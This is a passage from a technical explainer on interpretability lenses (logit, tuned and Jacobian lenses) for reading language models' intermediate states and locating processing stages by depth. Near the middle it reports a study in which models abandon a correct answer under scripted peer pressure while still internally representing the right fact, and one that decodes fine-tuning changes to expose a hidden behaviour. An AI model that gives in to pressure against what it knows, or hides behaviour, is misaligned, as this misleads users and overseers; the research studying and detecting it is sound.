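| Model's final output | 90% | 8% | 2% | – |
| Reading that shows the intermediate step | 8% | 2% | 90% | 3.2 bits |
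| Reading that reflects only that a number follows | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.5 bits |

The second reading leaves out the only result the model has computed so far, but its error is about a sixth as large, so training moves the translator towards this reading.

The translator probably can't carry out the second step. It applies the same matrix and vector to every text, so it can't look up the number of legs for one prompt and the colour for another. But it can learn which patterns in a hidden state tend to come with which kinds of next token. When the tuned lens shows the right answer early, the model may have computed it by then, or the translator may have supplied a common answer of the right kind.

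The causal tests of the tuned lens don't show whether it hides intermediate steps. If a translator turned "spider" into "8", erasing "spider" would lower the probability of "8" in both the lens's output and the model's, so the lens would pass the tests without ever showing "spider".

### English words on the way to Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens instead of the tuned lens for this reason. They wanted to know whether Llama-2, whose training data is about 90% English, passes through English when it works in other languages. If a middle state corresponds to an English word and the final output is Chinese, a tuned lens translator learns to convert one into the other. This training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

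Their prompts had one obvious next word. In the translation task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower). They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could compare the lens's probabilities for 花 and "flower" directly. The other tasks were repeating a word and filling in a missing one.

The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers. In the translation task, its readings fell into three phases:

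| Layers | Entropy of the lens's output | Language of the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither has noticeable probability |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

The smaller Llama-2 models showed the same pattern, and the paper reports initial evidence that Mistral-7B does too. The repetition task was a partial exception, because Chinese rose alongside English.

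Wendler and colleagues measured how closely each state aligns with the token vectors in the unembedding. On their scale, where a typical token vector scores 100%, the states stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of a middle state has little bearing on the immediate next token. They propose that the middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, not that the model translates into English and back.

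The logit lens could also add to the English bias. Suppose the concept of a flower raises "flower" and 花 equally, but the lens gives English words a constant advantage of 3 logits. "Flower" would then get a probability of 95% against 花, although the state favours neither language. The middle phase is therefore good evidence that these layers contain the meaning of the word, but weaker evidence that they favour English.

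The first phase is the least certain of the three. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 15 bits, so a distribution with 14 bits of entropy is almost uniform. Wendler and colleagues take this to mean that the early layers are still building up a representation of the input. But the logit lens could also produce a nearly uniform distribution from a state it can't decode.

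### The Jacobian lens

A lens that corrects for changed directions without training on the final answer would avoid both problems. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic) proposed one called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to an intermediate state affects the final states.

Because the last state is an earlier state plus all later updates, its derivative with respect to the earlier state is

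$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial u_k}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

This derivative, called a Jacobian, is a matrix with one row and one column for each entry of the residual stream. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of a change that the residual stream carries straight to the end. The sum represents how later layers respond to the change, for example by copying information from one direction to another.

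A change at position $t$ can also affect later positions, because attention carries information forward. The Jacobian lens averages over these positions as well:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity. The logit lens therefore assumes that later layers don't respond to what is in the state, while the Jacobian lens uses their average response.

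In the earlier rotation example, turning the state (3, 0) by 90 degrees made the logit lens show "dog" instead of "cat". If the later layers rotate the state back, their Jacobian is the reverse rotation. Multiplying the turned state by this Jacobian restores (3, 0), so the Jacobian lens shows "cat".

Averaging over many texts should keep the intermediate step visible. Suppose that adding one unit of the "spider" direction always raises the final logit of "spider" by 1. In the one text out of 100 that contains a question about legs, it also raises the logit of "8" by 5. The Jacobian for that text alone would rank "8" first. The average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "8", so the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first, even when applied to the text about legs.

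Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The calculation takes one backward pass per entry of the residual stream for each text, but researchers only have to do it once per model. By default, they stopped one layer before the end in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. They got fairly similar results when they held the attention patterns fixed, and when they counted only effects on the same position or only effects on later ones.

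The lens also gives each token a direction that researchers can use to change the state. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes it as $v = J_\ell^\top w$, where $w$ is the token's row of the unembedding with the linear part of the final normalisation folded in. The dot product of $v$ with a state is the token's score before rescaling. On average, $v$ is also the direction in which a small change to the state raises the token's score most.

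### No bias vector

The Jacobian lens has a matrix but no bias vector, so it corrects directions and leaves the shift in the average state uncorrected. Leaving aside effects on other positions, a linear approximation of the later layers that gets the averages right is

$$h_L \approx J_\ell h_\ell + (\mu_L - J_\ell \mu_\ell),$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_L$ are the average states at layer $\ell$ and at the last layer. The Jacobian lens leaves out the term in brackets. With the identity in place of $J_\ell$, this term is $\mu_L - \mu_\ell$, the constant that the logit lens leaves out.

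In the earlier two-token example, an early layer stores A as (3, 1) and B as (4, 0). Suppose the later layers swap the entries and add (0, −3). The Jacobian contains the swap but not the constant, so the lens turns A into (1, 3) and B into (0, 4). The output layer reads B from the second entry, so the lens ranks B first in both cases.

The Jacobian lens still helps in this example, because B's lead rises from 2 logits when the state stores A to 4 when it stores B, as it should. Comparing one token's score between texts works, but the ranking within a single text can be wrong.

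Adding the missing constant would bring the readings closer to the model's output, but it would also bring back the model's average prediction, which favors common words. For finding intermediate concepts, it seems more useful to subtract the average state and read $J_\ell(h_\ell - \mu_\ell)$, which shows only how the state differs from the average.

### What the three lenses show

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on prompts with known intermediate steps. The table shows the top tokens for three of their examples. Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.

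| Prompt | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step question with the answer "red" | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | "Mars" and "red", but word fragments below layer 58 | "red" from layer 38 |
| Working out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence | "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" | "nine", then "seven" | predictions of the output, with "nine" at lower ranks |
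| A fluorescent protein's sequence | a coherent series of intermediate concepts | mostly noise | the next letter of the sequence |

In the first example, the tuned lens shows "red" while the Jacobian lens has only reached "color". Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens detects early signs of what kind of token will follow and then shows the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" is a guess that happens to be correct. Asking the model about a blue planet would test this. If the tuned lens still showed "red" at layer 38, the translator would be supplying a typical colour rather than decoding the model's answer.

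One example follows up the work on Llama-2. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"). The Jacobian lens and the logit lens both show English words for "big" in intermediate layers. In the tuned lens, "big" ranks below predictions of the output, as Wendler and colleagues had expected.

The researchers then swapped the model's components along the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The Chinese answer changed to 长 ("long"), so the directions that the lens labels with English words do affect the answer. They could still represent concepts that both languages share, so the result doesn't prove that the model translates from English.

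In a broader comparison, Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts to test whether each lens ranked the intermediate concept among its top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. It beat the logit lens slightly on two-step questions and word associations, and substantially on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last overall and almost never found the intermediate concept in the association and poetry prompts.

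These tests measure whether a lens shows intermediate steps, not its general accuracy. In every prompt, the concept differs from the output, so predicting the output counts as a failure. In the association and poetry sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, and a tuned lens that predicted that token was doing what it was trained to do. Accepting a match at any layer also helps lenses whose readings change with depth, because they have more chances to match.

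The tuned lens matched the model's next-token distribution most closely, with the lowest KL divergence at every layer. The Jacobian lens had the highest divergence through most of the network, above even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since the Jacobian lens isn't meant to predict the output. The Jacobian lens's lack of a bias vector can't fully explain its higher divergence, because the logit lens doesn't have one either.

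### Does the model use what the Jacobian lens shows?

Experiments that change the state are better evidence than the readings alone. In the question about legs, the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left everything orthogonal to the two directions unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the tuned lens or the logit lens worked substantially less often. On two-step tasks, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept also changed the output about twice as much as erasing the other lenses' directions.

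Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the direction for "spider" contains some "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. They compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The concept swaps had their effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which supports the view that the model works out the concept first.

The researchers also built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split each probe into two parts. A few of the lens's token directions could reproduce the first part, which made up only about 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the model from restoring the concept along the lens's directions. Most of the effect therefore depends on the directions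 that the lens reads.

These results support the objection to the tuned lens. The model uses intermediate concepts that the tuned lens often ranks below predictions of the output. The Jacobian lens's developers ran the comparison themselves on Claude models, whose weights aren't public, so others can't repeat it exactly. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and test prompts for use on open models.

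### The readable range in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they show concepts that persist across several positions, and after that they turn into predictions of the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues set these limits with several statistics, such as how strongly a reading favours a few tokens and how often the top token stays the same from one position to the next. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points apart, so the lower limit falls somewhere between the samples at 33% and 38%. The sampling also makes the change look sharper than it is.

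The logit lens becomes useful later, from about 62% of the way through the model. Between 38% and 58%, the average cosine between its token directions and those of the Jacobian lens rises from near zero to around 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely have the same top token. In this range, the Jacobian lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses.

### Why the first third stays hard to read

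In layers below 38% depth, the tuned lens still predicts the model's output better than the other lenses do. If the Jacobian lens corrects the change in directions and finds little in those layers, the tuned lens's predictions must come from something other than that correction.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's readings differ from the logit lens's almost entirely because of the bias vector. The two lenses' token directions had a cosine of about 0.9 at these layers, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias vector, the KL divergence between the lenses' readings fell to nearly zero. The translator's matrix changed almost nothing, so the tuned lens amounted to the logit lens with a constant vector added to the state.

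They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input there. That is slightly too strong, because $W_U N(h_\ell + b_\ell)$ still depends on $h_\ell$ unless $b_\ell$ is much larger. But the finding supports the suspicion that the common words in early readings come from the translator. In this part of the network, the tuned lens is mostly showing a prediction that barely depends on the text, rather than skipping ahead to an answer.

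The result may not hold for all tuned lenses. In the original recipe, each matrix starts as the identity, so a matrix trained too briefly would look the same. In Pythia-6.9B, the first layer's top tokens also varied too much between texts for a constant to explain them.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the Jacobian lens finds so little in the early layers because they lack concepts that the model could put into words or because the lens can't read those concepts. One reason to suspect the lens is that it uses a single average matrix to approximate two thirds of the network or more, even though later layers respond differently to different texts.

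*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes another effect of distance. In its model, the lens weights a direction by a factor of $e^{T\chi}$, where $T$ is the number of layers still to come and $\chi$ is the rate at which a change along that direction grows per layer. The lens also gives more weight to directions whose effects are consistent across positions and texts. If changes along one direction grow by 5% per layer and changes along another stay the same size, the first direction gets 1.6 times the weight of the second with 10 layers to go, and almost 19 times with 60. A few fast-growing directions could then hide everything else in an early state. This would fit the finding that the token directions in Sonnet 4.5's early layers occupy only a small part of the available space.

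However, one experiment suggests that the model itself changes at around 38%. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in ordinary sentences with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. They measured how close the resulting state was to the state for each country alone, without using any lens. In early layers, the state changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From layer 38, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at a certain mixture.

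The experiment also shows that early states contain quite precise information about the mixture. When the input was a single country instead of a mixture, that country began to appear in the Jacobian lens after only a few layers. So the lens can detect some early content, at least when that content is the word the model has just received.

Blank readings can be misleading in later layers too. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width. The model continued them with line breaks at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. The Jacobian lens showed almost no numbers as it did so. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared in the readings and the model answered correctly. The model can therefore use information that the Jacobian lens doesn't show, even in the range where the lens works best.

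The lens also shows only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. An intermediate step may therefore have taken place even if the lens doesn't show it.

### Tests on open models

Independent tests on open models support the basic finding, but show smaller and less consistent advantages over the logit lens. In the largest test, *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave models two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After the model answered correctly, three scripted participants gave the same wrong answer, for example Rome. When the model switched to that answer, Ni and Zou looked for the unstated intermediate step, Spain, in its internal state.

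They chose the layers and hypotheses before running the tests. The table shows how often each lens ranked the unspoken fact among its top 100 tokens, minus the rate for an unrelated fact of the same kind.

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, with the model's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

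In a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens scored only 0.03, but its score rose to 0.25 when the first answer was hidden. The unstated step is therefore detectable in all four models under some conditions.

The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens depends partly on Ni and Zou's method. They used a top-100 cut-off because a top-10 cut-off left no suitable layers in Qwen3.5-4B. Without a cut-off, the logit lens also ranked the right fact above the unrelated one, about as clearly as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more clearly in Gemma. For Qwen3.6-27B, they had also selected layers where the Jacobian lens was already ahead on other questions.

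The comparison is fairer on Gemma, because its layers were chosen without using the logit lens. When the model answered alone, the two lenses scored almost the same, 0.82 and 0.78. The Jacobian lens scored clearly higher only when the model gave in.

The readable range also seems to start later in these models. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma, the Jacobian lens reliably found the unspoken step only from about three quarters of the way through the network, whereas the readable range in Sonnet 4.5 starts at 38%. But these figures use different criteria. Ni and Zou required a particular fact to rank highly in many cases, while the Sonnet 4.5 figure comes from general statistics of the readings.

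*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.5-4B to decode the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model's weights, looking for words that reveal a hidden behaviour. The lens improved the revealing word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The missing bias vector can't be the cause, since these directions are differences, not states with an average of their own. The unrelated tokens must come from the matrix, as they probably did in the failed replication on GPT-2.

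There are also informal reproductions, such as a small example on an open model in *J-Space*, an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest derivatives connect positions close together or involve a few particular positions. To make the matrix less noisy, it proposes averaging only over the pairs of positions with the largest derivatives and treating the rest as noise. This would also discard any important effects that are weak but widespread.

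Another refinement, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts states into eight groups and computes an average Jacobian for each. It then combines the eight matrices with weights chosen to make the lens show known intermediate steps, such as "heart" when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the J++-lens improved the ranking in all 12 settings.

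A lens fitted to known intermediate steps could make the opposite error to the tuned lens and favour "heart" even when the model reaches the answer without that step. But the J++-lens has only eight adjustable weights per layer, so it has far less room to learn such shortcuts than a translator with millions of parameters.

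## How far do stage boundaries move when the lens is changed?

A stage boundary is a layer where researchers judge that a model moves from one kind of processing to another. They often locate these boundaries by plotting a lens's readings against depth and looking for a change in the curve. Using a different lens on the same model can move that change by several layers or smooth it away. Experiments that don't use a lens also support some published boundaries.

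### Reading a boundary off a curve

Researchers use several rules to place a stage boundary. One is to take the first layer that reaches a threshold, such as 50% top-1 agreement with the model's final output. Another is to find where agreement rises most steeply from one layer to the next, and a third is to find the peak in entropy, after which the lens's predictions become more confident. Prediction depth is measured separately for each prediction, as the number of layers after which the lens's top token stops changing.

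The table gives the top-1 agreement, in percent, of two lenses on an invented model with 12 layers.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 85 | 100 |
| Tuned lens | 20 | 24 | 28 | 33 | 38 | 44 | 50 | 57 | 66 | 76 | 88 | 100 |

The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
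|---|---|---|
| First layer with 10% agreement | 8 | 1 |
| First layer with 50% agreement | 10 | 7 |
| First layer with 75% agreement | 11 | 10 |
| Steepest rise | 30 points, from layer 9 to 10 | 12 points, from 10 to 11 and from 11 to 12 |
| Average prediction depth | 10.0 | 6.8 |

The logit lens's curve is almost flat for seven layers and then climbs from 10% to 85% in three layers. From this curve alone, one might conclude that the model starts predicting at layer 9 or 10. The tuned lens gains between 4 and 12 points at every layer, so its curve has no sharp rise that could mark a boundary. Switching to the tuned lens moves the 50% point three layers earlier but the steepest rise slightly later, so the direction of the shift depends on which of the two defines the boundary.

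The averages in the last row assume that a prediction never changes again once it matches the final output. In that case, the share of predictions that have settled by layer $\ell$ equals the agreement $a_\ell$, and the average prediction depth is

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{11} (1 - a_\ell), \qquad a_0 = 0.$$

This gives $12 - 1.96 \approx 10.0$ for the logit lens and $12 - 5.24 \approx 6.8$ for the tuned lens. Real predictions can change back and forth, which raises the average. For example, if a token ranks first at layers 3 to 9, falls behind another token at layer 10 and returns to first at layer 11, its prediction depth is 11. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* recorded only when a token first reached the top, which would be layer 3 here.

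Part of the tuned lens's early agreement may come from a preference for common words. If that explained all of the 20% at layer 1, a fairer midpoint would be 60%, halfway between 20% and 100%. The tuned lens first reaches 60% at layer 9. The logit lens starts from zero, so its midpoint would stay at layer 10, and the shift would shrink from three layers to one.

Entropy peaks are hard to locate when the curve is flat. In the first half of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, for example, the logit lens's entropy barely changes, so small fluctuations would determine where the peak falls. The normalisation convention can also move the peak.

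The shift is smaller in the real 12-layer model from *Darkness Visible* than in the invented case. Assuming accuracy rises evenly between the measured layers, the tuned lens reaches half of the model's final accuracy just after layer 6, and the logit lens reaches it between layers 7 and 8. Both lenses make nearly half of their total gain in accuracy between layers 6 and 9, so the tuned lens does not remove the steep rise.

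### Four stages of inference

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's layers into four stages. The first layers join pieces of words and names into units ("detokenization"). The next layers build features, such as the meaning of a word in its context. From about the middle, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token ("prediction ensembling"), and the last layers suppress unlikely candidates ("residual sharpening"). The study covers 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

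Only some of the evidence depends on the unembedding:

| Stage | Evidence that uses the unembedding | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | None | Damage from deleting or swapping the first layer; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | High entropy under the logit lens | A probe for word meaning does best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Falling entropy and KL divergence; prediction neurons | Swapped layers behave differently from about the middle |
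| Residual sharpening | Suppression neurons | Larger MLP updates; lower output entropy when late layers run twice |

The researchers measured how much each layer matters by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones and comparing the model's real output before and after. The models generally kept 72–95% of their top-1 accuracy, but removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some. These results distinguish the two ends of the network from the middle, but they do not separate feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because the layers in both stages tolerate deletion and swapping.

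The boundary between those two stages depends most on the logit lens. Around the middle of the network, the entropy of the lens's predictions and their KL divergence from the final output begin to fall steadily. Lad and colleagues say the layers before that point make little progress towards predicting the next token. But Belrose and colleagues found that with the tuned lens, perplexity tends to fall with each successive layer, and their models included Pythia, one of the five families. The apparent lack of progress in the feature stage is therefore at least partly due to the logit lens.

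Prediction neurons are MLP neurons that raise the scores of a few particular tokens. They start to appear around the middle layers and are most common at about 85% of the depth. The test for them multiplies each neuron's output weights by the unembedding and selects neurons with a few large positive values among many small ones. It would miss a neuron in layer 5 that strongly promoted "cat" along a direction that later layers convert into output form. The number of prediction neurons and the KL curve both depend on how well a layer's directions match the unembedding, so the neuron count is not independent support for the stage boundaries. We would expect the two to change together even if drift caused both changes.

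The updates that layers write after being swapped provide better evidence. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared a moved layer's update with that of the layer normally in that position. About halfway through the network, the similarity dropped sharply, and the moved layer's updates also became closer to perpendicular to those of its neighbours. They interpret this change as the boundary between the second and third stages. Changing the lens would not move this boundary, because the comparison doesn't involve the vocabulary. But the comparison shows only that layers become more specialised, which could happen whether they work out a prediction or convert one into output form. The attention parts also become more redundant with depth in GPT-2 XL but less redundant in Pythia.

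Centred kernel alignment, another measure that doesn't use a lens, compares how two layers arrange the same texts relative to one another. By this measure, several models have blocks of similar layers. Rotating all of a layer's states together doesn't change the measure, so rotation alone could not create the blocks.

The probe for word meaning helps clarify what the middle boundary marks. It uses a word's state to classify whether, for example, "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaks in the middle layers, where the logit lens still shows high entropy. The states there already contain information that is probably useful for the prediction, and some of the later fall in entropy may come from converting it into output form. The paper concludes that the model has not yet used these features for prediction, but high entropy under the logit lens shows only that the unembedding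 cannot read them. The later layers may well add new information too, because identifying what "bank" means is different from predicting the next word.

For the last stage, the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the network made the model's real output more confident, and repeating an earlier block had less of this effect. This supports the idea that late layers sharpen the prediction, although repeating layers also takes the model outside the conditions it was trained for.

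Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can belong to several stages. The abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls the four stages a hypothesis, whereas the earlier abstract called them a framework.

### The change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Most of the evidence for a boundary in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B does not involve a lens. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how each layer interacts with the residual stream, mostly on ten maths word problems, and found several changes at about the same depth.

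The first is in the size of the updates, which stays fairly constant relative to the length of the stream through the first half, then drops sharply, especially in attention, before growing again in the last few layers. A growing stream makes an update of fixed length relatively smaller, but steady growth would make the decline gradual, not sudden.

The updates also change direction. They point partly against the existing stream for much of the first half of the network, and partly along it from the middle on. Csordás and colleagues describe this as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them. They acknowledge that the measure does not show new features when a layer writes them while erasing others. Negative cosines could also come from drift. To move "cat" from (3, 0) to (0, 3), for example, a layer has to add (−3, 3), which has a cosine of −0.71 with the old state even though no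 information is lost.

The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how later layers responded. If $u_k$ is the normal update of layer $k$ and $\bar u_k$ is its update after the skip, the relative change is

$$\frac{\|u_k - \bar u_k\|}{\|u_k\|}.$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates made by later layers much more than skipping one in the second half, although both had about the same effect on the final output. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction but work largely independently of one another.

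In a variant, they skipped the layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later ones. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few at the very top. Part of this is unavoidable, because a change at a late layer has fewer attention steps left to carry it to other positions. But a layer just past the middle still has nearly half the network above it, so this does not explain a sudden drop there.

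These results come from the model's own updates and output, so changing the lens would not affect them. Csordás and colleagues use the logit lens only as a check. From about the same layer, the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output falls, and their top five tokens overlap more. A tuned lens might show this convergence starting earlier, but the other evidence for the boundary would remain.

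It is less clear whether that boundary marks new information or alignment with the vocabulary. The most relevant experiment, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the state at one layer and position at a time with an average state, which removed the state's information about the text. On an arithmetic question, replacing the states at the question's tokens changed the answer only up to about the middle of the network. The result was less clear on a two-step factual question, but replacements in the second half again had little effect. So in these examples, the answer position seems to have gathered what it needs from the rest of the text by mid-depth. The remaining layers could still compute something new from that information, or they could convert an existing answer into output form. The paper describes them as refining the output distribution, which could mean either.

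### Kinship questions and the two-thirds mark

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* finds a later boundary with the same lens. It gave five families of models short stories about family relations and asked how two of the people were related. The answer was always one of 14 words, such as "aunt" or "grandson". In all the models, the logit lens gave these words a high total probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers.

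The paper says that its result matches the stages of Lad and colleagues precisely, but their prediction stage begins around the middle. Lad and colleagues look for where entropy starts to fall on ordinary text, while the paper looks for where a few words reach high probability on a narrow task. The depth at which models become readable also varies between families, with Phi-4 earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest. If drift lasts longer in Qwen2.5, that alone could produce this difference.

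In these models, entropy falls while the kinship words are readable, then rises again in the final layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens's top token was correct on up to 50% of the hardest questions at intermediate layers but on only 10% at the end, where the model often predicted a blank line to fill in. This may be partly because the study did not use the prompt format intended for this model. Such an example has a prediction depth in the last layers, although the correct answer was readable much earlier.

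The study also used patching, which does not depend on a lens. The researchers changed one family relation in a story, then restored the original state at a single layer and position to see whether the original answer came back. Patching showed that models generally began to combine information across positions earlier when the chain of relations was longer. The logit lens showed the opposite order in some larger models, where answers to longer chains became readable several layers later than answers to short ones. The depth at which an answer becomes readable is therefore a poor guide to when the model starts computing it.

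### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

The most detailed depth study from 2026 to use both kinds of lens is the one by Lombardo and colleagues. They divide their eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models into three phases:

| Phase | Share of depth | Trained lens's top-1 agreement | Logit lens's top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 19.8% ± 6.9 | rises from about 20% to 35% | about 1% |
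| Hoisting Overriding | 59.0% ± 12.4 | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Focal Convergence | 21.2% ± 8.6 | continues to rise | 30–50% |

In the paper's interpretation, the model first stores several candidate tokens in overlapping directions, then raises one above the others, and finally writes that token in a form the unembedding can read. The layer-1 figure of about 20% comes from the introduction, which shows the two 32-billion-parameter models. The results section gives 28–33% for the same layer, so the starting level is uncertain.

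In these models, top-1 agreement passes 50% during the middle phase with the trained lens, whereas with the logit lens it doesn't pass 50% before the last fifth of the network.

Lombardo and colleagues define their phases by the rise, plateau and fall in similarity between the directions that neighbouring layers' corrections alter most, rather than by agreement. (The translator's matrix at layer $\ell$ is $I + A_\ell$, where $A_\ell$ is the correction.) To locate the boundaries, they split the similarity curve at the middle of the network. In each half, they draw a straight line between the curve's ends and choose the layer where the curve is furthest from that line. They combine the results from the strongest 5%, 10% and 15% of directions.

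The phases grow at different rates as models get larger. For each extra layer in Qwen2.5, the first phase grows by only 0.11 layers and the last phase not at all, so the middle phase accounts for nearly all the extra depth. In OLMo2, the first phase grows by 0.26 layers, the middle by 0.62 and the last by 0.11. Csordás and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion when they trained linear maps from the states of Qwen2.5 1.5B to those of the 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had stretched every part of the smaller one equally. These models have 28 and 48 layers, so equal stretching would add about four layers to each outer phase, compared with about two for the first and none for the last in Lombardo and colleagues' results. The pattern in the linear maps may be too coarse to resolve a difference this small.

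### Do the phases describe the model or its translators?

The method of Lombardo and colleagues will find three phases in almost any curve that rises and falls, because it places one boundary in each half. Consider the parabola $s(x) = 4x(1-x)$, where $x$ runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. In the first half, the straight line is $2x$, and the gap between it and the curve is

$$4x(1-x) - 2x = 2x - 4x^2,$$

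which is largest at $x = 1/4$. By symmetry, the second boundary is at $3/4$. The method therefore divides a smooth curve with no plateau into phases of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the averages reported for the eight models differ from these by less than one of the paper's own margins. The researchers show that a single-peaked curve fits their data well, but this does not show that the curve has three separate parts.

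The directions themselves are also partly a matter of how the translator is written. Doubling a translator's matrix and bias leaves its predictions the same but changes the correction. Suppose a matrix in two dimensions multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 0.1:

| Translator | Multiplies coordinates by | Correction $A_\ell$ | Coordinate corrected most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 and 0.1 | +0.5 and −0.9 | Second |
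| Doubled | 3.0 and 0.2 | +2.0 and −0.8 | First |

The two translators make identical predictions but have perpendicular main directions. Pettyjohn and colleagues likewise found that quite different matrices can reproduce a model's output about equally well. In practice, every translator starts from the identity and trains with the same settings, which probably keeps their scales comparable. But the smoothness of the curve could partly come from this shared training setup.

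The similarity measure ignores the size of the correction, so a layer whose matrix is almost the identity counts as much as one with a large correction. When the correction is tiny, random variation in training could determine its main directions and make neighbouring layers look unrelated. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrices changed almost nothing in the first third of the network. If the same holds in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, the rise in the first phase could occur because the translators have little to correct, rather than because the model is reorganising its predictions.

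Some results come from the model alone. The effective number of dimensions in the hidden states rises through the first phase and peaks near its end, and the updates become up to ten times longer in the last phase. Both suggest that something in the model changes with depth. The updates stay nearly perpendicular to the stream throughout, most so in the middle phase and least in the last. Since this measure of the angle drops the sign of the cosine, it can't confirm the switch from erasing to strengthening in Llama 3.1 70B.

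These measurements support the broad account better than the exact boundaries. Averages would also differ between three arbitrary parts of a smooth trend, and the trained lens's own agreement rises steadily through both boundaries. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation rests on correlations, without causal interventions. Retraining the translators with different seeds and settings would test the boundaries directly. If the boundaries moved by many layers while the predictions stayed the same, they would reflect the translators rather than the model. One could also apply the same method for drawing boundaries to a measure of the hidden states alone and see whether it picked the same layers.

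### Prediction depth and training time

Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses on prediction depth, the number of layers a model's answer takes to settle, using Pythia 12B and multiple-choice tasks. They reasoned that examples with a high prediction depth should be difficult, and that the model should have learned difficult examples late in training. Using 143 saved versions of the model, they found the training step after which its answer to each example no longer changed. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this step and the example's prediction depth in the finished model.

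| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 |
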